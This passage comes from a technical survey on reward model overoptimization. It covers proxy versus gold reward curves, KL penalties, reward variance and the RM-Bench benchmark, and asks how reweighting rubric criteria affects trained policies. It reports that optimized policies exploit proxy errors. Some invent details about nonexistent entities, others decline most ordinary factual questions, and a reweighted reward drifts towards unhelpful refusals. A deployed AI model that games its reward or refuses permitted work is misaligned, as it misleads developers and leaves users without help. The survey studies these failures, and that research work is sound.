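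*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows how the penalty's strength changes the effect of errors in the proxy. Under a penalty of strength λ, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(R/λ), where R is the answer's proxy reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. An error of size ε in the reward therefore multiplies the answer's probability by exp(ε/λ) before rescaling, and halving λ squares that factor.

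### Revisions of the curve

If rewards are normally distributed, the ideal policy increases the reward it maximizes by exactly σ√(2KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the starting policy. This is why √KL is a natural horizontal axis. For other distributions, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the exact gain is λ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the starting and optimized policies. Their formula revises the account of how the optimized reward rises, but doesn't replace the two fitted formulas for how gold scores fall.

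In their tests on summarization and avoiding harmful answers, best-of-n came close to this limit at every KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO fell well short even after extensive tuning. This agrees with the 2022 finding that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

The same theory offers a cheap test for a reweighting. Take a stored pool of answers to a prompt, with rewards Rᵢ under one set of weights and gold scores gᵢ. The expected gold score of the ideal policy is approximately

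Σ gᵢ exp(Rᵢ/λ) / Σ exp(Rᵢ/λ)

A developer can compute this for both weightings at many values of λ without training anything, provided the pool has enough gold scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that about 1,000 answers per prompt were usually enough, although small values of λ need more. Aouad and colleagues used both this calculation and best-of-n, and found the slow growth with log M under both. Neither calculation can detect an exploit that is absent from the pool, and an actual GRPO run may end up far from the ideal policy.

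Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested a prediction that Gao and colleagues had derived but not tested. If developers split training into k rounds and train a new proxy for each on the latest policy's answers, the 2022 formula predicts an extra gold score of βd log k, provided the coefficients α and β stay the same. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of PPO with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 70 million and 160 million. Overoptimization tended to shrink with each round as the proxies came closer to the gold model, so the coefficients did not stay the same. For most variants the gains tapered off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest round's.

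Two 2025 papers reuse or extend the formulas in narrower ways. *RePO* fits the 2022 curve to a method that trains directly on preference pairs. It uses GPT-4's verdicts as the gold judgment and replaces d with the gap in reward between better and worse answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* derives conditions under which best-of-n selection with an imperfect proxy must eventually reduce the true reward.

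The published formulas for GRPO describe how the reward that training maximizes, not the gold score, changes as training progresses. Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models*, trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that this reward rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, with little gain after about 80% of one pass through the data. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) derives this levelling off from a model of the training dynamics. A developer can use a flat reward curve to decide when to stop paying for compute, but gold scores could have started falling long before the curve flattened.

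### Reading the curves for a reweighting

Gao and colleagues varied the size and training data of their proxy reward models, but they did not vary the weights on separate criteria. Their method is easy to apply to reweighting because each set of weights defines a different proxy, though their formulas may not fit the results. In the previous section's example with the misleading phrase, quality under the new weights falls and then partly recovers as n grows, a pattern neither formula can reproduce. The plot should therefore show the measured points alongside any fitted curve.

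Comparing two weightings at the same KL divergence takes more care in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n, because runs with the same training settings can reach different KL divergences. In the two-criterion example, the new weights raise the variance of the reward from 0.75 to 1.63. With normally distributed rewards, the ideal policy's KL divergence is that variance divided by 2λ², so at the same penalty strength, the new weights move the policy 2.2 times as far in KL divergence. The new weights could then look worse only because their run went further past its peak. To avoid this, developers can save regular checkpoints and estimate gold scores at matching KL divergences, as Wang and colleagues did at 4 nats by interpolating between neighbouring checkpoints.

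The slope, the peak and the decline are also worth reporting separately. The slope matters most for light selection. The peak is how good the policy can get, but only if someone monitors gold scores and stops in time. The decline is how much quality is lost by stopping late. Later work on mathematics summarizes overoptimization as a single number, γ, which is convenient for ranking reward models but can't show which of the three has changed.

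Raw proxy rewards can't be used to compare weightings, because doubling every weight doubles the reward without changing which answer scores highest. Wahi notes that the gap between proxy and true reward also changes with the proxy's units and offset, and recommends reporting the two rewards separately. Dividing the proxy reward by its standard deviation removes the units but still doesn't show which weighting selects better answers. In the two-criterion example without the phrase, the best of 64 answers is the same number of standard deviations above the average proxy reward under both weightings, even though the new weights select better answers.

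Policies with similar gold curves can also behave very differently. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen policies against two proxies with the same held-out agreement, 79.8%. By the end of training, the share of the gain in proxy reward that was not matched by gold scores was 41% with one proxy and 43% with the other. When asked about nonexistent studies, laws and companies, policies trained against the first proxy invented details 97% of the time. Policies trained against the other did not answer 67% of ordinary factual questions, and mostly explained how to look the answer up instead. A developer could not have told from the gold curves alone which habit a policy had learned.

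### When the gold model is wrong

As Gao and colleagues state, the method's main limitation is that it measures only the gap between the proxy and the labels. A proxy trained on a gold model's labels can't reveal the further gap between the labels and what people want. Their riddle happens to show this second gap. Among 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one that described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the correct answer, "A sponge".

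Random disagreement among human labelers is a smaller concern. Aouad and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking, and the peak still grew at roughly the same slow rate. A bias that the gold model shares with the proxy is harder to remove, because averaging over more labels doesn't help.

Raychev and colleagues found signs of this. Their gold model, trained on Reddit votes, agreed with held-out votes on 79% of human-written story pairs. It usually rated policies higher if the judges that trained them gave only a verdict than if the judges reasoned first. At its peak, one of these highly rated policies began 94% of its stories with the same line. When a different language model compared the two kinds of policy in two settings, its choice matched the gold model's ranking in only 42 of 80 pairs, which is too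 close to half to confirm that ranking.

If a reweighting is meant to reduce the influence of length or confident tone, the gold model therefore needs checking before anyone trusts the curve. People or a program could verify a sample of the answers chosen by each weighting, especially those near and beyond the peak, where optimized answers differ most from the ones the gold model was trained on.

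## Held-out accuracy compared with the policies it should predict

Developers would like to use held-out agreement instead of a gold curve because measuring it requires only labeled pairs, while tracing the curve requires a training run or a large pool of answers for each set of weights. To test whether this works, several research groups have optimized policies against reward models of known agreement and compared the results.

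### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served as the gold model for the other nine, giving 90 pairs of proxy and gold models. The researchers optimized a Llama 3 policy against each reward model, using best-of-n and PPO without a KL penalty. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy by the gain from optimizing the gold model directly. A ratio of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold model.

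They measured agreement on RewardBench, a widely used set of answer pairs. Agreement had a correlation of 0.75 with the ratio under best-of-n and 0.64 under PPO, so a linear fit on agreement would explain about 57% of the ratio's variation under best-of-n and 41% under PPO. Choosing the proxy with the highest agreement was also an unreliable way to get the best policy. The average rank they report for that proxy's policy implies that it was the best of the nine in fewer than half of the PPO comparisons.

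Proxies with similar agreement could behave quite differently as n grew. Gold scores hardly fell for any proxy with one gold model, but fell for nearly all of them with another. Wen and colleagues derived the curve that would link agreement to results if independent noise were the only error, as in the earlier two-criterion example without the misleading phrase. Some of their proxies were far from this curve, even though random label flips should produce errors fairly close to independent noise. A reward model that overrates long answers has a systematic error, so agreement may predict its results even less well.

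Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out labels, failed to predict overoptimization even among near-identical reward models. They trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. The five differed slightly in validation loss, and the one with the highest loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had suspected that equal validation loss means equal robustness. This result is evidence against that, but five models with small differences can't settle the question.

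Scoring each answer by the lowest of the five rewards prevented overoptimization under best-of-n, which suggests that selection had been exploiting errors specific to individual models. A developer who retrains a reward model after changing its training mixture should therefore train several copies of both the old and new versions, because an improvement due to a lucky seed could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the reweighting.

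### Choosing better pairs

Agreement also depends on which pairs of answers go into the test. Wen and colleagues expected that pairs written by the policy might predict its results better than RewardBench's mixture of sources, but they found no consistent improvement. The quality of the answers mattered more. The most informative pairs for best-of-n paired a middling answer with a poor one, while those for PPO paired a very good answer with a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy further, into a range where the proxy has to distinguish good answers from better ones.

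Agreement also became a worse predictor of PPO results when the researchers replaced RewardBench prompts with rewritten ones. Agreement on mathematics pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics prompts, but only 0.15 with PPO results on the same prompts, which is awkward for anyone reweighting towards reasoning. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO training.

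Testing five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 under best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 under PPO. For the same total number of answers, adding answers per prompt usually helped more than adding prompts. But ranking five answers takes more comparisons, and when the researchers fixed the number of comparisons, the advantage disappeared under PPO. Later work on mathematics extends the idea of testing more answers per prompt by using answers from many models.

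### Reward variance

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be a poor training signal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with the reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the answers that the current policy gives to a prompt:

Var(R) = average of (R(y) − R̄)² = ½ · average of (R(y) − R(y′))²

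Here y and y′ are two independent answers from the policy, and R̄ is the policy's average reward on that prompt. In the second form, the variance is half the average squared difference between the two answers' rewards.

Reinforcement learning makes an answer more probable according to how far its reward lies above the policy's average. If nearly all the answers the policy is likely to write earn about the same reward, every adjustment is tiny and the objective is almost flat. This alone would not rule out a slow start followed by rapid progress. Razin and colleagues prove that the flatness persists for a while, because low variance also limits how quickly the gradient can grow. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

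(average reward variance of the starting policy)^(−1/3)

This bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy, and it doesn't depend on agreement. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 rank three answers the same way as scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, but their variance is 2,500 times smaller, which makes the theorem's minimum time about 14 times longer.

In that case, the developer could simply multiply all the rewards by 50. Razin and colleagues put rewards on a common scale before comparing them, so that the variance reflects more than the choice of units. The problem is harder when a reward model's scores differ widely only among answers the policy almost never writes. Such a model may rank a benchmark's answers perfectly while giving the policy's own answers nearly equal scores.

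Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to improve the policy, while an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast if it gives a very high reward to one good answer that the policy already produces fairly often. Unlike the proof of the time bound, this proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

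### An accurate reward that taught slowly

Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with RLOO and used the public reward model ArmoRM as the gold judge. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A sixth reward model ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together.

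| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Agreement on the policy's answers | Agreement on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

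The squeezed version improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward did. After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with agreement on the policy's answers and −0.51 with agreement on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and agreement had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

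These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative values may not hold in general. The early lead of high-variance proxies did not always last, because with longer training, gold scores under the proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold score with less KL divergence.

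The best reward model also depends on the policy, because the variance is an average over that policy's answers. A reward model that separates good proofs from excellent ones gives a strong signal to a policy that writes both, but almost none to a policy that writes neither. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models on several Pythia and Llama policies and found that the best one varied with the policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but not in gold reward, because of its errors.

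### A weighting that agrees better and teaches more slowly

Reweighting changes the reward variance as well as the ranking. In the earlier two-criterion example, moving weight to the reasoning grade raised the variance because that grade varied more than the other. When few answers pass the reasoning criterion, the same change can lower the variance.

Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answer to a hard mathematics problem. The rubric has yes-or-no criteria for a fully valid derivation, a suitable method and detailed working. Their weights change from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, respectively.

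| Answer | Share of the policy's answers | True quality | Reward, old weights | Reward, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable method, brief | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suitable method, detailed, with a slip | 29% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Fully valid, brief | 1% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The old weights rank the detailed answer with the slip above the valid one. On a test set with equal numbers of each kind of pair, they score 67% and the new weights score 100%. But with the new weights, the reward variance drops from 0.133 to 0.015, and the minimum time in the theorem roughly doubles. For the simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer, true quality initially rises 3.8 times as fast under the old weights. This is because the old weights give a large reward for the most common improvement, from an unsuitable method to a suitable one, and the new weights give a quarter as much.

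The new weights produce a better policy if optimization goes far enough. The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty gives an average quality of 0.35 for the old weights and 0.23 for the new at a penalty strength of 0.5. At a weaker penalty of 0.15, the figures are 0.50 and 0.79, because the policy shifts towards the answer with the slip under the old weights and towards the valid one under the new. A developer who compared the two after a short run or under a strong penalty would reject the better weights.

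GRPO would remove much of the early difference. In 53% of groups of 64 answers, none are valid, so the rewards take only two values and GRPO's rescaling within the group makes the two weightings identical. But the rescaling also magnifies noise in the grader's scores, so it doesn't make up for a reward that barely separates the policy's answers.

Developers can compute the reward variance for any weighting from stored criterion scores:

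Var(R) = Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼ wₖ Cov(sⱼ, sₖ)

They should calculate the covariances within each prompt and average the variances over prompts, since differences between easy and hard prompts don't help the policy choose among answers to the same prompt. A yes-or-no criterion that a fraction p of answers pass has variance p(1 − p). A criterion that only 1% pass therefore needs about five times the weight of one that half pass to contribute as much variance. A best-of-n test can't reveal this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so ArmoRM and its squeezed version would select the same answer from every pool.

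### Votes from people on nine trained policies

The two largest validation efforts used public reward models and realistic tasks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. It contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. It also contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that a program can mark as right or wrong.

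To find out which measurements predict a good policy, the researchers used nine leading reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained the copies to make the top-scoring answer more likely relative to another of the 16. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies and three unmodified models.

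The best policy was rated 1216, compared with 1178 for the model before training. Four of the nine reward models produced policies rated between 1172 and 1176, no better than the starting model, even though the researchers had chosen all nine partly for their high RewardBench scores. Among these nine, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final ratings.

Simple agreement with human votes predicted the ratings better than any other measure, with a correlation of 0.77. Correlations rose to as high as 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average. Measures of whether a reward model ranked 20 well-known language models in the right order were almost useless. These results are more encouraging for held-out agreement than those of Wen and colleagues, but the conditions were favorable, because the test pairs and most of the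 training prompts came from the same website, whose visitors also judged the policies.

DPO also used a fixed set of answers from the starting model, so any new exploits that emerged during training couldn't be rewarded. In this respect, the experiment resembles best-of-16 more than PPO. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

They also adjusted the Arena ratings for the style of the answers. After the adjustment, agreement with human votes predicted the ratings slightly less well, while the measures based on verified answers predicted them as well as before. This favors using a test set with verified answers to evaluate a reweighting meant to reduce the influence of style.

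### Where best-of-n and reinforcement learning part

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict results from best-of-n sampling and PPO. For best-of-n, they used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from the model Tulu 3 8B SFT on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark scores and average task results was 0.87. They then ran PPO on the same model with 17 reward models, some of which they had deliberately made poor or mismatched to the policy. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1 on the PPO evaluation tasks, which differed somewhat from the best-of-n tasks.

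| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched to the policy | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three trained on flipped labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from a different model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine matched reward models, a 19-point difference in benchmark score had almost no effect on PPO scores. The reward model with the highest benchmark score also gave the best best-of-16 result, but its PPO policy barely improved on the starting point. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark and PPO scores works out to about 0.7, but it falls to about 0.2 when the worst reward model is excluded.

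Malik and colleagues attribute the split to the match between reward model and policy. PPO worked best when the two came from the same model family and when the reward model had been trained on prompts like those used in PPO. The same pattern appeared on four other tests, including RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model favors substance over style. Differences in reward variance may be part of the reason, since a reward model can separate one policy's answers better than another's.

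Reweighting usually leaves the underlying model and its training prompts unchanged, so any mismatch affects the old and new weights alike. The narrow range of PPO scores is therefore the more relevant warning. That range may also understate the differences between reward models, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs. Two reward models with the same peak score look equal in their table, even if one policy would have collapsed soon afterwards.

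*R-Align* (2026) describes such a collapse. Its two reward models were language models that judge answers in writing, and they scored similarly on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. Each provided the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy under the same settings. The training reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests of science, coding and instruction following, while the other deteriorated sharply.

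Raychev and colleagues found that which of two judges is better can depend on when policy training stops. They trained one policy against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that had received extra training, and another against the same kind of judge without it. The first policy reached a higher peak, with a gold rating of 803, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the other policy's 542. In a separate comparison of checkpoints from a judge's training, the most accurate checkpoint did not produce the strongest policy.

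Measuring agreement on the right prompts seems to help. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), agreement on prompts from the policy's own training set predicted which reward model would work best far better than agreement on RewardBench 2 did, which correlated negatively with the results. The pattern held with another dataset and another gold model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more closely with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. That comparison comes from the benchmark's own paper and uses the kind of task the benchmark was built for.

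### What poor agreement rules out

Very low agreement is still a good reason to reject a reward model. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the reward model that scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, far below chance, reduced the policy's task score from 54.1 to 38.0. One that scored 21.9 produced no real improvement. For best-of-n, Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model can beat one that ranks every answer correctly.

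Most reweightings don't reach these extremes. The old and new weights both rank most pairs correctly, and the developer has to decide whether a modest rise in agreement, such as from 69.6% to 74.9% in the two-criterion example, will lead to a better policy. In this middle range, PPO results hardly varied with the benchmark score. If a new weighting drops to chance on an important category of prompt, the developer can reject it without training anything, but a gain of five points doesn't justify skipping the best-of-n curve or a trial run.

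## RM-Bench: telling correct answers from well-presented ones

Held-out agreement is hard to interpret when the better answer in each pair also looks better. Many test sets pair an answer from a strong language model with one from a weaker model, and the two differ in style as well as accuracy. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) points out that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the preferred answer often puts the final result in a box, while the rejected one puts it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model can do well on such pairs by relying on formatting alone, so a reweighting that shifts credit from formatting to reasoning could lower its score.

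*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that varies correctness and presentation separately, so it is a natural first check on a reweighted reward model.

### Right and wrong answers from the same model

The benchmark has 1,327 prompts: 129 in chat, 228 in code, 529 in mathematics and 441 in safety. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both the right answer and the wrong one. In code and mathematics, the researchers sampled several answers to each problem, checked them with unit tests or against the known result, and kept one that passed and one that failed. In chat, they prompted GPT-4o to insert a factual error into its own correct answer, and human annotators checked both versions.

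Of the safety prompts, 157 are harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right answer is to help, and the wrong one is to refuse. The other 284 are harmful requests, so refusing is right and complying is wrong. An uncensored Llama model wrote the wrong answers to these harmful requests, and GPT-4o wrote all the other answers.

GPT-4o's answers were already long and used Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the Markdown to make a plain detailed version, then summarize that to make a concise one. Each prompt therefore has a right answer and a wrong answer in each of the three styles. Length varies far more between styles in chat than in code. In chat, the right answers average 40 tokens (words or parts of words) in the concise style and 423 in the Markdown style, while in code they average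 503 and 664.

### Easy, normal and hard accuracy

Comparing every right answer with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which form a 3×3 matrix:

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

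The reward model gets a separate accuracy for each cell. Normal accuracy is the average over the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy is the average over the three cells where the right answer has the richer presentation, and hard accuracy is the average over the three where the wrong answer does. Random guessing gives 50% on every measure. The overall scores give the four domains equal weight, even though they differ in size.

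Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about Schrödinger's cat and a public 8-billion-parameter reward model. A one-sentence answer correctly saying that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but only lowered its score to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct one. The comparison between 4.48 and 4.47 counts as a success when measuring accuracy, although the Bradley–Terry formula turns that gap into a preference of barely more than 50% for the correct answer.

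### Scores in 2024 and since

Of the 36 reward models in the 2024 results, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy, 70.1%. It scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, where the wrong answer has the richer presentation. The hard score would be much lower without safety, where the model reached 93%. It scored 33.9% on hard comparisons in chat, 30.7% in code and 28.4% in mathematics, so it chose the wrong solution in more than two-thirds of the hard mathematics comparisons. Only 10 of the 36 reward models exceeded 50% on hard comparisons overall.

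Scores have risen a lot since then. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports accuracy of 97.6% on easy comparisons, 96.9% on normal ones and 93.5% on hard ones for an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained on 40 million preference pairs. The version trained on a curated subset of 26 million pairs reached 86.5% on hard comparisons. A Qwen3 model of the same size from the same series reached only 70.1%, so the underlying model matters as well as the data. GPT-4o averaged 73.1% as a judge on this benchmark, even though it had written most of the answers.

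Developers still use the benchmark, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) includes it among its main tests. But if a reward model already scores above 90% on every kind of comparison, two weightings have little room to differ in score, so the developer needs harder pairs to tell them apart.

### When high hard accuracy means a taste for short answers

A reward model that ignored presentation would have similar accuracy on easy, normal and hard comparisons. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a language model that Liu and colleagues also tested as a reward model, scored 57.5%, 67.6% and 69.4%. It did better when the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted, which means it leaned towards short, plain answers. Its hard accuracy was the second highest of the 36 models. The highest, 69.6%, came from another model that did worse on easy comparisons than on hard ones.

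A rough calculation can separate skill at finding errors from a taste for one style. Suppose that when a right and a wrong answer share a style, the difference in their rewards is normally distributed with mean d and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that richer presentation adds a bonus b to an answer's reward. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

normal = Φ(d), easy = Φ(d + b), hard = Φ(d − b)

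The normal accuracy gives d, and half the difference between Φ⁻¹(easy) and Φ⁻¹(hard) gives b. Applied to four of the published results in mathematics, this yields:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness, d | Presentation, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 64.9% | 68.2% | 67.4% | 0.47 | −0.03 |
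| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 44.5% | 52.3% | 60.0% | 0.06 | −0.20 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on Nectar | 32.1% | 47.8% | 63.6% | −0.06 | −0.41 |

For the Skywork model, presentation mattered about twice as much as correctness. InternLM2 and the Tulu model trained on Nectar, a public preference dataset, have similar hard accuracy for different reasons. InternLM2 picks the right solution about two-thirds of the time regardless of style, while the Tulu model does no better than chance when both solutions have the same style.

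If a reweighting only shrinks the presentation bonus b, hard accuracy can rise no higher than normal accuracy, which it reaches when b is zero. If it rises further, the reward has begun to penalize detail. With d fixed at 0.41, cutting b from 0.86 to zero would raise hard accuracy from 33% to 66% and lower easy accuracy from 90% to 66%. The average would rise only from 63% to 66%, so it is a poor measure of style bias. In the 2024 results, SOLAR averaged 64.8% and a Qwen2 reward model averaged 64.9%, but their hard accuracies were 69.4% and 34.5%.

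### Raising hard accuracy by retraining

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) changed the weights on a reward model's training pairs instead of the weights on criteria. They estimated how increasing the weight of each of 74,508 preference pairs would affect the model's errors on RM-Bench. They then solved for weights that should increase errors on easy comparisons and reduce them on hard ones, and retrained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model with those weights. In a separate run, they based the weights only on the difference in length between the two answers in each pair.

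| Weights on training pairs | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (mean of five runs) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| From estimated effects on RM-Bench (mean of five runs) | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Equal (one run) | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| From length alone (one run) | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The length-based weights raised hard accuracy the most but produced by far the worst reward model. Hard accuracy ended up above normal accuracy, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. Wang, Donoway and Murfet did not tune the strength of this version, so a milder one might do better. The methods for removing length during training, covered in a later section, might also do better.

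The more careful weights raised hard accuracy by 14 points, but normal accuracy fell slightly. The reward model relied less on presentation but did not get better at finding errors. Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% in chat but stayed at about 29% in code.

As a side effect, easy accuracy on the harmless but alarming safety questions dropped from 96.3% to 52.2%. Here a long, helpful answer should beat a short refusal, so a reward that gives less credit for length starts to favor the refusal. The researchers traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs of the same form. Their method had given these pairs little weight and reversed the preference in 27% of them. Restoring the pairs' normal weight brought easy accuracy on these questions back to 83.0% without reducing overall hard accuracy. Lowering the weight on detail in a rubric could have the same effect, so a developer should check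 whether the new weights favor unhelpful refusals.

RM-Bench both guided the training and measured its success, so these results probably overstate how well the method works. It's also unclear whether the gain would persist under optimization, because no policy was trained against the new reward model.

### Separate scores for correctness and verbosity

Reweighting criteria depends on each score measuring the criterion it is meant to measure. Liu and colleagues tested this by plotting the correctness and verbosity scores that Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a large reward model, gave to the concise and detailed answers. If the scores worked as intended, right answers would score higher on correctness than wrong ones regardless of length, and detailed answers would score higher on verbosity than concise ones whether or not they were right.

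Right and wrong answers separated clearly on correctness only in safety, where one answer refuses and the other complies. In mathematics and code, the two groups overlapped heavily. The plot somewhat overstates the failure because it pools answers to different prompts, so the groups can overlap even when a right answer scores higher than the wrong answer to the same problem. But Nemotron's normal accuracy, which compares answers to the same problem, was only about 60% in both mathematics and code.

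Reweighting can do little about this. For a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt, the difference in reward is

ΔR = w₁·Δcorrectness + w₂·Δverbosity

When both answers have the same style, the verbosity difference is close to zero, so the sign of ΔR depends on the correctness difference alone. Raising w₁ from 0.5 to 0.9 widens the gap but doesn't change which answer scores higher. If both answers have the same correctness score, no choice of weights can separate them by correctness.

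The divisor problem from the start shows the same limit on hard comparisons. The grader mostly misses the mistake in the long answer C, so the short, correct answer A would beat it only if the derivation had more than 93% of the weight. If the grader missed the mistake completely and gave C full marks for its derivation, A could at best tie, and only if presentation had no weight. The developer would have to improve the grader or add a criterion that checks the factorization.

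### Does the benchmark predict policy quality?

Liu and colleagues also claim that RM-Bench scores correlate strongly with the quality of trained policies. They tested this with four Tulu 2.5 reward models with 13 billion parameters, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset, and the four policies trained against them with PPO. The correlation between the reward models' RM-Bench scores and the policies' results on mathematics, code and safety tasks was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench.

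Both p-values correspond to 12 data points, one for each of the four reward models in each of the three domains. These points aren't independent, because three come from each reward model and its policy. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.04 to 0.85, which includes RewardBench's 0.21. With only four independent points, a correlation of 0.55 would have a p-value of 0.45. The result is very weak evidence that the benchmark is useful, though it is compatible with that.

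The choice of measure matters too. Liu and colleagues used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety, but normal accuracy for code, on the grounds that code answers tend to share a style. In mathematics, this choice decides which of the four reward models looks best:

| Training data | Hard accuracy, mathematics | Normal accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 63.6% | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 36.0% | 56.3% |
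| StackExchange | 15.9% | 51.2% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 13.9% | 50.9% |

The model trained on Nectar ranks first by a wide margin on hard accuracy and last on normal accuracy. It counts as the best judge of mathematics in the correlation because it gives short answers higher scores.

A second comparison, in chat, is closer to the purpose of reweighting. Reward models with higher hard accuracy produced policies whose scores depended less on length and Markdown. Developers would want this result, but it again rests on four policies. Three of the four reward models had hard accuracies between 12.6% and 20.2%, and the fourth, trained on HH-RLHF, reached 52.8%, so the trend depends heavily on that one model.

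RM-Bench may be more useful for best-of-n. Liu and colleagues found that reward models with higher scores gave larger improvements when selecting among a 13-billion-parameter Tulu model's answers to programming and mathematics problems. This fits the contrast Malik and colleagues found between best-of-n and PPO. Liu and colleagues warn that the correlation with trained policies may not hold for other base models or training methods. The next section covers an independent test on mathematics that examines style variants more directly.

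### Biases beyond length and Markdown

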